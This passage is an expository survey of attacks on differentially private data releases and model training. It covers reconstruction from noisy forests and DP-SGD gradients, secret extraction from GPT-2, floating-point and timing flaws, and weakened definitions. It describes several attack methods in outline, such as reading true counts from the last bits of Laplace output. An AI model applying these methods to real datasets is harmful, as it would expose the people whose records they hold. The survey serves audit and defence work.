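Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, extended the attack to forests with Laplace noise in the counts. The software chooses the questions at random without using the data, so the whole privacy budget goes to the counts, divided equally among the trees. The attacker knows the forest, ε and the number of records, but nobody's attributes. Because of the noise, many tables could have produced the published counts, so the solver looks for the table that would require the most probable noise.

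They measured the error by pairing each reconstructed record with a real one for the best overall match, then counting the share of wrong attributes. The table shows the results for ten trees, each up to five questions deep, again with 100 training records.

| | COMPAS | Adult | Credit card customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21% | 25% | 26% |
| ε = 0.1 | 29% | 31% | 32% |
| ε = 1 | 16% | 19% | 24% |
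| ε = 5 | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| ε = 10 | 6% | 13% | 16% |
| ε = 30 | 5% | 11% | 13% |

A COMPAS record has 15 yes-or-no attributes. At ε = 5, the attacker got about one wrong, while random guessing got about three wrong. Gorgé and colleagues conclude that a model can satisfy differential privacy and still leak a significant portion of its training data.

Their baseline, random guessing, is too weak to show this at small ε. It treats every possible value as equally likely, but anyone with general knowledge of the population would know that some are much more common than others. At ε = 1, each of the ten trees gets a tenth of the budget, so the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 14. The true counts in a tree with 32 leaves and two counts per leaf average only 1.6. Counts this noisy can reveal very little about a particular offender, so most of the improvement over random guessing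 probably comes from knowing which values are common. A comparison with a second sample from the same population would separate the effect of this general knowledge from leakage about individual offenders, but Gorgé and colleagues didn't make one.

At ε = 10 and above, the errors are small enough that the attacker is probably recovering real individual detail. Differential privacy guarantees very little at those budgets, so this doesn't conflict with it. The limit for many targets covers this attack, so Gorgé and colleagues are wrong to write that differential privacy doesn't directly provide theoretical protection against reconstruction of a dataset. But at ε = 5, that limit would still let an attacker correctly guess 99.3% of evenly split yes-or-no attributes.

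They also report that the only forests fully robust to the attack were no more accurate than always predicting the most common class. Their detailed results contain a few exceptions, all in forests of one tree or of 20 to 30 trees. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy depends heavily on having only 100 training records. The same noise would reduce accuracy much less in a forest trained on 100,000 people, and each person would have less influence on the forest.

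More trees give the attacker more equations, but each tree gets a smaller share of the privacy budget, so its counts are noisier. The attack usually worked best with five to ten trees.

### Images from DP-SGD

An image is much harder to reconstruct than a row of yes-or-no answers, and the attacker's success depends heavily on what she already knows. In *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can choose the model and its loss function but knows nothing about the images except their size. She might run the central server in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without handing over their data.

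The attacker replaces the model with a weighted sum of the image's pixels and uses that sum as the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the image itself, so without differential privacy she gets a perfect copy. DP-SGD clips the gradient and adds noise, so she sees only a faint, noisy image.

Ziller and colleagues measure the result by its correlation with the original, which ignores overall brightness. For an image of N numbers and a noise multiplier σ, the expected correlation is at most

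√(1 / (1 + Nσ²)).

With N = 1,000 and σ = 1, the limit is 3.2%, so the image is practically invisible. If the attacker can observe the same image at T training steps, she can average the results, which replaces σ² with σ²/T. Ten steps raise the limit to 10%, and 100,000 steps to 99.5%.

An attacker with a shortlist does far better with the same information. If she knows that the target is one of ten images, she only has to pick the best match. With σ = 1, she can be right up to 38.9% of the time after one step and up to 97% after ten, compared with 10% for a random guess. The MNIST test with a known digit used this kind of shortlist.

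Ziller and colleagues argue that the shortlist is unrealistic, since an attacker who already has the image has no reason to reconstruct it. This is a fair objection for photographs, but less so for medical records, where the shortlist may be the few diagnoses that fit a patient's age and symptoms. Their formula for the correlation also applies only to an attacker who uses the noisy gradient as it is. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so an attacker who smooths the result could achieve a higher correlation than the formula gives.

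Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derive a limit that covers such an attacker. Theirs is an informed adversary who also knows the population the images come from and sees every noisy update. If an image consists of m numbers, training reveals at most γ bits about it, and h measures in bits how unpredictable such images are, then the average squared error of any reconstruction is at least

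(m / 2πe) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m),

apart from a correction for rounding. Every additional m bits of leakage halves the smallest possible error (the square root of this expression). The designer can calculate a limit on γ before training, from the noise and the batch sizes alone.

The formula can give a weak limit for a whole photograph, because the pixels are far from independent. Bourne and Allison therefore mix and regroup the pixel values into small blocks and apply the formula to each, allowing for the possibility that all the leaked bits concern that block. The resulting limits still guarantee some error at ε above 10 on four image datasets, including photographs of celebrities' faces. The limits can also apply to error measured by perceived similarity instead of by pixels. When Bourne and Allison ran strong attacks for comparison, they still found a gap between the error the attacks achieved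 and the guaranteed error.

The limit applies to the average error over all images. An attack that recovered one image in a hundred perfectly and learned nothing about the rest would hardly change that average, so the limit offers little reassurance to people with unusual images.

### Passwords and names in language models

Swanberg and colleagues applied their limits to secrets in the training text of a language model. They measure the gain as (success after the release − success before) / (1 − success before), which is 0 if the attacker learns nothing and 1 if she becomes certain. When δ is negligible, their limit for one secret with prior probability p can be written as

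gain ≤ p(e^ε − 1) / (1 + p(e^ε − 1)).

The next table shows the largest ε that keeps the gain at or below 5% for the easiest secret of each kind. The prior probabilities for names and passwords are rough values that follow from the formula.

| Secret | Chance of guessing it beforehand | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 17.8 |
| Most predictable name in an email | about 0.5% | 2.37 |
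| Most common nine-digit password | about 18% | 0.25 |

Earlier researchers often tested language models by planting random numbers in the training text and trying to extract them. A model can pass this test at ε = 10 and still offer no useful guarantee to someone with a popular password, because the limit on an attacker's gain is then close to 100%. At ε = 1, the limit is 24% for the most popular password and far below 5% for a typical one.

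Swanberg and colleagues also attacked GPT-2 after training it with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets. Each secret was one of ten newly invented tokens, with probabilities that imitated random numbers, passwords or names on a smaller scale. The attacker knew these probabilities and the label that preceded each secret. She combined the probabilities with the trained model's prediction of the next token and chose the most likely one.

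To judge the attack, they compared it with an ideal attack on a simpler mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise directly to the secrets. The ideal attacker makes the best possible use of the noisy result. Her success almost exactly matched the theoretical limit for uniformly random secrets but fell short of it for passwords and names, so the limit is probably too pessimistic for those.

The attack on GPT-2 did nearly as well as the ideal attack at ε = 1, where no attack can gain much, and at ε = 100, where there is little protection. At ε = 10 it did much worse than the ideal attack. Swanberg and colleagues think this is because the attacker saw only the finished model, while the guarantee covers every step of training, including information from early steps that the finished model no longer contains.

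### Recovering a column from noisy counts

In another experiment, Swanberg and colleagues tested an attacker who knows all but one of the columns for everyone and uses them together. They drew tables of 100 records from statistical models of two real datasets: the American Community Survey (16 attributes) and calls to the San Francisco fire department (10 attributes). The mechanism published noisy counts for every combination of three attributes that included the hidden one, which made 105 tables of counts for the survey.

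The attacker guesses the hidden column, calculates the counts that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess step by step to bring the counts closer to the published ones. She never changes the columns she knows.

At ε = 1, the attacker correctly recovered the sex of 65 of the 100 people in the survey data. With only the known columns and the statistical model, she would have got 56 right. This baseline is unusually strong because her prior came from the same model that generated the records. She could therefore learn nothing new about the population from the release, so apart from luck, the nine extra correct guesses must come from the records themselves.

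That is a much larger leak than the 0.2-point gap for MST at the same ε. This table was ten times smaller, so each person had more influence on it. The attacker also saw the noisy counts directly instead of rows generated from them, and she used her knowledge of all 100 people at once.

At ε = 3, the attacker lost her advantage over someone using the prior alone when more than five columns of each record were hidden. The theoretical limit didn't always fall along with the attack's success. For the fire department data, the limit was about the same for three hidden columns as for one, but the attack was much less successful with three.

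### Failed attacks and theoretical limits

Swanberg and colleagues note that researchers' best reconstruction attacks on DP-SGD have failed at values of ε between 100 and a billion. These failures don't establish that a large ε is safe in practice, because an attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can learn, and a better one may be found later. A theoretical limit covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has invented yet.

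Some attacks fail because the attack itself is weak. At ε = 0.1, the solver's reconstructions of the random forests' training data had more errors than random guesses. Golob and colleagues found that simple membership attacks, based on the distance to the nearest synthetic row, did little better than chance on differentially private tables, even at ε = 1,000. Yet in earlier work on two of the same generators, the team had found that membership inference kept improving as ε rose to 1,000.

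Other attacks fail because the task they attempt is too hard. An attacker who can't reconstruct a face from a noisy gradient may still be able to pick it out of ten photographs.

The following table compares the attacks' measured success with the limits for three of the experiments. The limits for income ignore δ and follow from the rule that adding a person's record can reduce the chance of an error about them by at most a factor of e^ε. The limit for sex is the number of correct guesses that an attacker would exceed only 5% of the time.

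| Hidden attribute | ε | Without the target's record, or from the prior | Measured | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from MST data | 1 | 54.7% | 54.9% | 83% |
| Income, from MST data | 10 | 61.6% | 62.6% | over 99.9% |
| Sex, from noisy counts | 1 | 56% | 65% | 84% |

The last two columns differ partly because the limits must also hold against an attacker who knows every other record in full, and neither of these attackers does. They also differ because the limits are too loose for uneven priors, as the ideal attack on passwords and names showed.

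The rest comes from weak attacks. When Swanberg and colleagues removed the noise, the same attack on the counts recovered the entire hidden column. The attack therefore works well on exact counts but makes poor use of noisy ones, and Swanberg and colleagues call for attacks designed for differentially private releases.

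## How does the protection fail in practice?

The theoretical limits on attackers apply only if the software does what the proofs assume. Researchers have broken many systems that claimed differential privacy, in some cases recovering every record exactly. These attacks are consistent with the postprocessing theorem, because either the output wasn't differentially private, the attacker had another source of information, or the guarantee was weaker than people thought.

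### Noise on a real computer

The proof for a noisy count assumes that the noise can be any real number. Most software stores such numbers in 64-bit double-precision floating point, which can represent only certain values. These values are closer together near zero, with as many between 0.25 and 0.5 as between 0.5 and 1.

*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that rounding in floating-point arithmetic can destroy the privacy guarantee. Software usually produces Laplace noise by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, taking its logarithm and multiplying by the noise scale. Rounding makes some values come up too often and others never, and which values never come up depends on the true count. With ε = 1/3, for example, the software can publish 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² if the true count is 1, but not if it is 0. It can publish the next possible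 number, 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵², if the count is 0, but not if it is 1. An attacker who has narrowed the count down to 0 or 1 can therefore read the answer from the last digits.

Larger noise doesn't help. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the noise is typically in the hundreds of thousands or more, yet a single output still rules out one of two neighbouring counts almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this flaw to recover a database of 18,000 records from the query system PINQ, with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total claimed ε below 10⁻⁶. The three other general-purpose systems he examined had the same flaw.

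The postprocessing theorem doesn't help here because it applies only to outputs that already satisfy differential privacy. If one dataset has a 40% chance of producing an output that its neighbour could never produce, δ must be at least 0.4.

Mironov rounds the sum of the true answer and the noise, coarsely enough that the possible outputs are the same for every dataset. For a count limited to 10,000 at ε = 1, this means publishing a whole number, and the proven guarantee is weaker than ε = 1 by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Rounding the noise before adding it isn't a reliable fix, because two true answers may differ by less than the rounding step.

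Rounding errors can also make a designer underestimate sensitivity. Mironov gives the example of a sum that starts with 2³⁰, about a billion, and subtracts a tiny number about a billion times. Increasing the first number by 1 should change the total by 1, but the computer then rounds away every later subtraction, so the total changes by 129. Noise designed for a sensitivity of 1 would be far too small.

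Several libraries adopted other fixes, but *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed a new flaw in three of them: IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. Adding noise to a true count of 1 always gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but adding it to 0 returns the noise itself, which may not be a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. At ε = 1, about a quarter of outputs let an attacker distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1.

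IBM's library had used a method from *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (Holohan and Braghin, 2021), which was meant to make reversing the noise calculation take too much computing power. Differential privacy normally doesn't assume that an attacker's computing power is limited, and the new attack didn't have to reverse anything. Haney and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with the whole range of possible results, then repeatedly splits it into two equally probable halves and keeps one at random, until every number left would round to the same stored value. This is equivalent to drawing an exact real number and rounding it once.

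Gaussian noise has similar problems. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) attacked DP-SGD in Opacus, Meta's library for private training. They could tell whether a batch contained a particular record with a success rate of up to 92.56%. The library's developers then proposed a fix.

These problems are not fully solved. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that the fixes in popular libraries leave a mismatch between the continuous noise in the proofs and the finite precision of computers. Mironov thought that fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces numbers evenly, was immune to his attack. But *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies weaknesses in fixed-point systems where several parties generate noise together.

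Discrete noise, which takes only evenly spaced values such as whole numbers, avoids the floating-point problem. For code that still uses floating point, *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) proposes an automatic method to prove that the program is ε-differentially private with the arithmetic it actually uses. Earlier tools either ignored floating point or could only find violations.

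### Training code that doesn't match its analysis

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from uncertainty about which records it used at each step. The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same small, independent chance of entering each batch. Batch sizes then vary, which slows training on modern hardware. Many developers instead shuffle the data, cut it into equal batches and work through them in order, but still report the ε calculated for Poisson sampling.

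Shuffling uses every record exactly once in each pass through the data, while Poisson sampling may use a record several times or not at all. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the two methods' privacy guarantees can differ substantially.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference with a privacy audit. The auditor runs the training many times, sometimes with a target record and sometimes without. An attacker guesses from each result whether the record was there. Suppose she wrongly says "present" in 5% of the runs without the record and misses it in 5% of the runs with it. She is then 19 times as likely to say "present" when the record is there as when it isn't. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(19), or about 2.9, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. Auditors use the upper ends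 of the confidence intervals for both error rates, so a lucky run of guesses is unlikely to make a true claim look false.

In one test, a model trained on pictures of clothing had a claimed ε of 1. With batches of 100 images, an audit showed that the real value was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the audit's lower bound was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. The largest gaps appeared with small batches and with attackers who could insert gradients they had chosen. These results therefore don't show that an ordinary user of the model could identify its training data, but differential privacy has to hold against strong attackers too.

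Some code shuffles even less thoroughly, for example by forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 1.0 for this variant when the claimed value was 0.1. They found this or another incomplete kind of shuffling in 2.6% of public repositories of ordinary machine learning code, which developers might reuse for private training.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do proper Poisson sampling at scale with massively parallel computation. But *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

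A second mismatch comes from the batch size that DP-SGD divides by after adding noise to the sum of the gradients. Dividing by a fixed number is postprocessing, which can't weaken the guarantee. But many programs divide by the actual batch size, or by the expected one, which is the number of training records times the sampling rate. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added record, both numbers depend on the private data, so the division uses the data again.

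Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, show how dividing the noisy gradient sum by the expected batch size can reveal a record. The noise that remains after the division is 25% larger for a dataset of four records than for one of five. An attacker gets thousands of samples of this noise from a model with thousands of parameters, and can use them to estimate its size. Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods on datasets of four and five images, and all four leaked more than their authors had claimed.

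They also calculate that the three methods that divide by the expected batch size give weaker guarantees than claimed on a full set of 60,000 images. But the difference at each step is small. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, an attacker who knew everything about one step except the size of the noise could tell the two datasets apart only about 50.6% of the time. With 1,000 such steps, the attacker's success rate would rise to about 68%.

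She learns the number of training records this way. Under the replace-one version of differential privacy, the two datasets being compared have the same number of records, so dividing by the expected batch size is harmless. The fault is therefore partly a disagreement about the definition, but a developer who promises the add-or-remove version still has to account for the division.

Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so on a small dataset one extra record can change the divisor from 1 to 2. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier audit that measured an ε of about 2.5 where the library reported 1.2. That audit found the reported figure accurate for large datasets, but Wang and colleagues argue that it can be too low for those as well.

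Software that generates synthetic data can break the guarantee before it adds any noise. A generator usually needs the lowest and highest possible values for each column. Suppose it takes these limits from a hospital's private table and produces ages across the whole range. If the synthetic table contains a 104-year-old, the real one must contain somebody at least that old. Replacing that patient with a younger one would make the output impossible, however much noise the generator adds to its counts. A safe generator uses a range that doesn't depend on the table, such as 0 to 120, or spends part of its privacy budget on estimating one. An auditor who tests only typical patients would miss this fault, so the test records should include extreme ones.

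### Information that bypasses the noise

A mechanism can produce exactly the right distribution of outputs and still reveal its noise through its running time. Jin and colleagues found that some programs for discrete noise in effect toss a coin until it comes up heads and use the number of tosses to set the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer to produce. An attacker who times the program can estimate the noise and subtract it from the published answer. In tests on noisy sums, this worked up to 99.65% of the time.

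To exploit the running time, an attacker must be able to measure it precisely, for example by sending queries to the database herself or renting space on the same cloud server. Somebody who downloads a finished table can't do this. The postprocessing theorem covers the published sum but not the running time, because the proof doesn't include the running time in the output. An audit would reveal the leak only if the auditor also gave the attacker the running times.

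Exact figures published beside noisy ones also fall outside the guarantee. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau published each state's exact population and the exact number of housing units in each area, as Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022) note in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*. Moving one person from Ohio to Texas would change two exact totals, so the privacy guarantee can't cover that change. It can still cover a change to the person's race or age within Ohio. Nobody knows all the other residents of a state, so its exact population reveals very little about any one resident, but an exact count of patients in a small clinic would be much riskier.

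An organisation can also undermine its own limit by resetting the privacy budget. Suppose a hospital allows a total ε of 1 per month and publishes one noisy count of diabetes patients each month. If the patients stay the same, the total ε for the year is 12, and anybody can average the counts to remove much of the noise. A patient with a lifelong illness needs protection for longer than a month, but an audit of one month's release would not reveal the problem because that release stays within the monthly limit.

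### Noise added to each attribute or word

Many local DP systems collect several answers from each person and randomise each answer separately. Suppose a health survey uses randomised response with ε = 1 for every question. One question is about diabetes and another is about metformin, a diabetes drug. Say 80% of people with diabetes take it, and 2% of other people do.

The respondent's randomised answer about diabetes can multiply an attacker's odds that she has the disease by at most e, or about 2.7. A "yes" to the question about metformin has a probability of 0.64 if she has diabetes and 0.28 if she doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by another 2.3. Together, the two answers can raise an estimate of 50% to 86%, compared with 73% for the first answer alone.

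Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency Triad*, call the first effect direct leakage and the second correlation-induced leakage. The second can occur even if the survey never asks about diabetes. For an answer y to a related question, and two possible values x and x′ of the target attribute, they define it as

L = ln max Pr[y | x] / Pr[y | x′],

with the maximum taken over y, x and x′. The total leakage about an attribute is at most ε plus the sum of L over all the related questions. For the metformin question L is 0.83. With four questions as informative as this one, the total could reach 4.3, which is enough to raise an estimate of 50% to almost 99%.

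If the survey asked about metformin with no noise, L would rise only to ln(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7, because even an exact answer about the drug leaves some doubt about the disease.

Designers can use these figures to give each question a suitable budget, but they must know how the attributes are related. Old or unrepresentative data could make them underestimate the leakage. The time needed to calculate the worst case over a range of possible relationships can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. Jayawardana and colleagues therefore summarise each pair of attributes in three numbers, which give a quick upper limit on the leakage between them. The limit holds if the true relationship lies within the range the designer allowed for. The researchers suggest that designers of an income survey could learn these relationships from the first few states and use them to set the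 budgets in the others, with some allowance for differences between states.

By composition, five answers with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 5 for the person, so it is wrong to describe the whole survey as having ε = 1. To find this mistake, an auditor has to change all of a person's answers at once. An audit that changes one answer and looks only at its randomised version would correctly find that ε is at most 1 for that answer.

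The attacker's existing knowledge matters in audits too. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues built an auditing method for local DP that accounts for attackers who already know part of the target's record. For every mechanism they tested, its estimates of ε were closer to the true value than those of an earlier tool that assumed no such knowledge.

This problem is worse in text because its words are so closely related. Suppose a program replaces words in a medical note at random and produces the sentence "She injects insulin before meals because of her arthritis." Most readers would guess that the original word was "diabetes". A language model can do this for a whole document because it has learned which words usually occur together and can use the better-preserved words to correct the rest.

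The model uses only the altered text, so its processing is postprocessing and doesn't weaken the guarantee for each word. If a single word of the original note had been different, the altered note would have been nearly as likely. But a diagnosis affects many words, and the guarantee for one word doesn't hide what they have in common. With ε = 1 per word, a 200-word note has a total ε of 200. To protect the diagnosis, the designer needs to make the whole note, or all of a patient's notes, the privacy unit.

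### Weaker definitions with the same symbol

Some researchers have tried to make data more accurate by weakening the definition of differential privacy. The ordinary definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, while individual differential privacy covers only pairs that include the real dataset, on the reasoning that a hospital doesn't need to protect patients in tables that don't exist. A group of economists and statisticians who opposed the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy wrote that such mechanisms "may be sensible".

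This weaker definition lets the curator add less noise when no single change to the real data would affect the answer much. Protivash and colleagues show that the amount of noise then reveals the data. In their example, six people have incomes of 5, 8, 15, 16, 17 and 18. An attacker asks whether more than three of them earn less than 10, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Only two do, so changing one record couldn't change the answer, and the curator returns exactly 0. She then asks whether more than two do. One changed record could now make the answer yes, so the curator adds noise. With an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, the result is a number like 9,450,462,192.9.

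She can infer from the exact 0 that at most two people earn less than 10. The absurdly large number implies that the count is two or three, so it must be two. The noise meant to protect the answer has made it more informative than a plain "no".

Protivash and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 45,211 bank customers with 17 attributes each. For the two attacks on parts of a record, the attacker knew a customer's age, marital status, education, type of job and whether they had a housing loan. This combination of details was unique for 1,815 customers, and the table gives the average number of queries for them.

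| What the attacker wants | Queries under individual differential privacy | Queries with exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm that a person is in the data | 2 | 1 |
| A customer's balance | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| The rest of a customer's record | 131.2 | 131.2 |
| The entire dataset | 5,418,936 | 5,200,591 |

The supposed protection barely slowed the attacker. The full reconstruction took about 120 queries per person and used a claimed total ε of only 0.0005. She could have made that total as small as she liked by using a smaller ε for each query.

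A curator could block the full attack by refusing to answer millions of questions, or by publishing only a fixed set of tables. But an attacker can learn one customer's balance with 30 well-chosen questions, and the official accounting would give the curator no reason to stop at 30.

Adding some noise to every answer doesn't solve the problem either. If the curator uses one amount of noise for safe answers and twice as much for sensitive ones, the attacker can repeat a question and infer which amount was used from how much the results vary. With 100 repetitions, a simple test was right in 98.8% of simulations. With 1,000, it made no mistakes in two million simulations. Splitting the same tiny ε among the repetitions keeps the claimed total unchanged.

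Individual differential privacy has the postprocessing property, and its budgets add up in the usual way, but these two properties are not enough to make a definition safe. They only preserve the original guarantee, which here allows the curator to choose the noise by looking at the private data. An ordinary audit would quickly reveal the problem, because the auditor could run the software on two neighbouring datasets, one that gets an exact answer and one that gets a noisy answer, and easily tell the results apart.

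A related definition, bootstrap differential privacy, considers only datasets made up of records that occur in the real one. Protivash and colleagues show that an attacker can use its standard mechanism to learn which distinct records exist, though not how many people share each one. They also prove that the definition reduces to ordinary differential privacy if it has to work for every possible dataset and the choice of mechanism cannot depend on the private data.

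### Budgets too large to promise much

Software can satisfy the definition of differential privacy and still guarantee almost no privacy if ε is too large. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) found that developers often chose whatever ε gave an acceptable model. One early deep learning method needed an ε proportional to the number of parameters, so ε could reach several million.

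Jayaraman and Evans trained logistic regressions and neural networks on two datasets with a range of privacy budgets. Strong guarantees made the models useless. At budgets that left the models accurate enough to be useful, the guarantees were "essentially meaningless", although the attacks they tried recovered relatively little. Later methods have improved on these results, but part of the conflict between privacy and accuracy is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that, for one pass through the data with either shuffling or Poisson sampling, DP-SGD can't combine very low noise with a strong guarantee against a worst-case attacker.

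A lower reported ε can come from a better proof rather than better protection. A more precise privacy accountant may give ε = 2 for a training run where an older one gave ε = 5. The noise is the same, so the model is exactly as private as before. But if the developer then reduces the noise until the new accountant gives ε = 5, the new model leaks more than the old one did at the same published ε. Jayaraman and Evans found this pattern when they compared several accounting methods.

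A published ε also means little without its privacy unit and scope. The ε of 10.6 for the 2020 census, for example, covered only one of eight geographic levels.

An audit can't expose an oversized privacy budget, ε, as a fault, because the software still meets its stated guarantee. A low audit result doesn't show that a large ε is safe either, because the number of training runs limits how high the result can be. Even if the attacker made no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the target's record and 1,000 without it, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that ε was at least about 5.6, and the true value could be far higher.
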